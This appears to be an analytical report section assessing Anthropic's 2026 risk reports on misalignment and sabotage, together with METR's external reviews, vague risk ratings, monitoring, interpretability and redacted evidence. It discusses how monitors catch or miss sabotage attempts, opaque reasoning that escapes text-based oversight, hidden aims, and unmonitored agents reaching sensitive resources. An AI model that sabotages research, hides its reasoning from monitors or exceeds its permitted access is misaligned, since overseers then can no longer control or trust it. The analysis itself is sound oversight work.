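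For reversible harms, the case for the safeguards also depends on repeated attempts. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that many of these would occur where the company monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt independently, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But repetition does not help if the monitor cannot detect that kind of attempt. Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible harms, where the first success could be decisive.

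### What the ratings mean

Anthropic's ratings have no numerical thresholds, so readers can interpret them differently. In the second row of the table, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" to mean 1 in 3, which multiply to 1 in 300. Another might choose 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. Both could agree with Anthropic's ratings while their risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 300.

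The February report gives some guidance through examples. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Most real uses fall between these two cases.

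Anthropic is more precise about how large a harm has to be. In February it said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses the thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

A rating can also describe either marginal or absolute risk, a distinction Anthropic made in February. *Marginal* risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers, while *absolute* risk is what would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies release equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them would change little, even though the danger from all five is high.

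Anthropic has good reasons to avoid numbers. Nobody has a record of similar catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and a figure such as 0.3% could make a guess look like a measurement. But Anthropic could still publish a range for each rating and label it as judgement. Readers could then see how large the step from "very low" to "low" was, and compare later ratings with the published ranges.

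A more definite threshold makes disagreement easier to identify. For automated research, Anthropic's policy refers to progress at twice its pace before AI assistance. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

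### METR's review of October 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that this kind of assessment would detect a higher risk.

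These judgements are consistent because a model can be misaligned without being able to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, an inspector might agree that a bridge is unlikely to collapse this month because only cyclists use it, but still reject the engineer's calculations about the steel. The inspector's agreement would no longer apply once lorries started to cross.

METR's agreement is similarly limited to models with roughly the abilities that Mythos 5 and Model 2 had in July. It gives little reason to expect a low risk from a much more capable successor trained and monitored in the same way. The agreement depends on limits in the models' abilities that companies are trying to remove. A reader who sees only that an independent reviewer agreed with "low" could easily miss that dependence.

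An assessment is informative only if it would probably have given a different result had the risk been high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the assessment returns "low" for 95% of low risks and 80% of high ones, a "low" result reduces that chance only to about 9%. If it still returned "low" for 95% of low risks but for just 10% of high ones, the same result would reduce the chance to about 1%. METR's doubt about whether a higher risk would have been detected therefore weakens the report as evidence, even if the report's conclusion is correct.

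The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. More access might have made their view of the argument more or less favourable.

METR cannot require Anthropic to do anything when it accepts a rating but rejects the reasoning. A regulator with a similar opinion of an offshore safety case could tell the operator to improve it before starting work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. The policy commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive external review.

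### The part played by interpretability

Interpretability had a supporting role in these arguments. METR's summary lists seven kinds of evidence in the pilot, including capability tests, alignment audits and the observed behaviour of deployed models, but interpretability is not a separate category. In the February report, "exploratory interpretability investigations" are one of seven headings under the claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic used these investigations to help show that it could trust its other evidence.

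Anthropic relied more visibly on what models could not do without writing out their reasoning. Its February report includes a separate claim that models have limited opaque reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not appear in the text. This kind of argument gets weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and AISI's tests show that they are doing so.

Better interpretability could address METR's objection about instinctual misalignment, because a bad aim that leaves no trace in the text might still be detectable in the activations. But a search that finds nothing supports a safety case only if researchers know how often it would miss a real problem. They could estimate this by training models with hidden aims and checking how many their tools find. They would still have to argue that accidental aims are as easy to find as planted ones.

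### Who writes the argument and who sees the evidence

An obvious objection to these reports is that Anthropic writes them and profits from continuing its work. In February the company concluded that this work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because, by its own assessment, the risks were low and its position at the frontier let it do beneficial things.

Operators write the safety cases in older industries too, since they know their systems best. Anthropic has also been frank about some of its failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes several that the company disclosed in August, including training that exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The August report includes a review by Claude, but a review by a model of the same family does not replace an independent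 one.

METR has also written its own assessment. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), published in May, assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concentrating on agents that might run without authorisation. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) argued that regularly assessing a whole company is a much more promising approach to misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. This makes sense because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside can use it.

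Outsiders have to rely on METR partly because Anthropic withholds some of the evidence. Its reasons are that some details could help people misuse its models and others are commercially sensitive. METR thought the redactions in the pilot were small and struck a reasonable balance. METR (2026) saw five passages omitted from the public version when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026.

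The withheld material has mattered more since then. In October, examples missing from the public version of the August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR published a separate report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

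The reviewers' independence is also open to question. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says its updated rules would require a reviewer in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees.

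*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that checking companies' safety arguments is premature because their claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks researchers most urgently need much more concrete evidence. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. Publication could also let companies learn one another's methods in enough detail to copy them.

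Developers can both publish evidence and write safety cases, and a safety case can help them choose which evidence to publish. The August report identifies an assumption about covert capabilities as one on which much of the argument depends, so evidence about those capabilities would be especially valuable. But readers need to see that evidence themselves. They know that the withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but they cannot tell whether the examples should have lowered it further.
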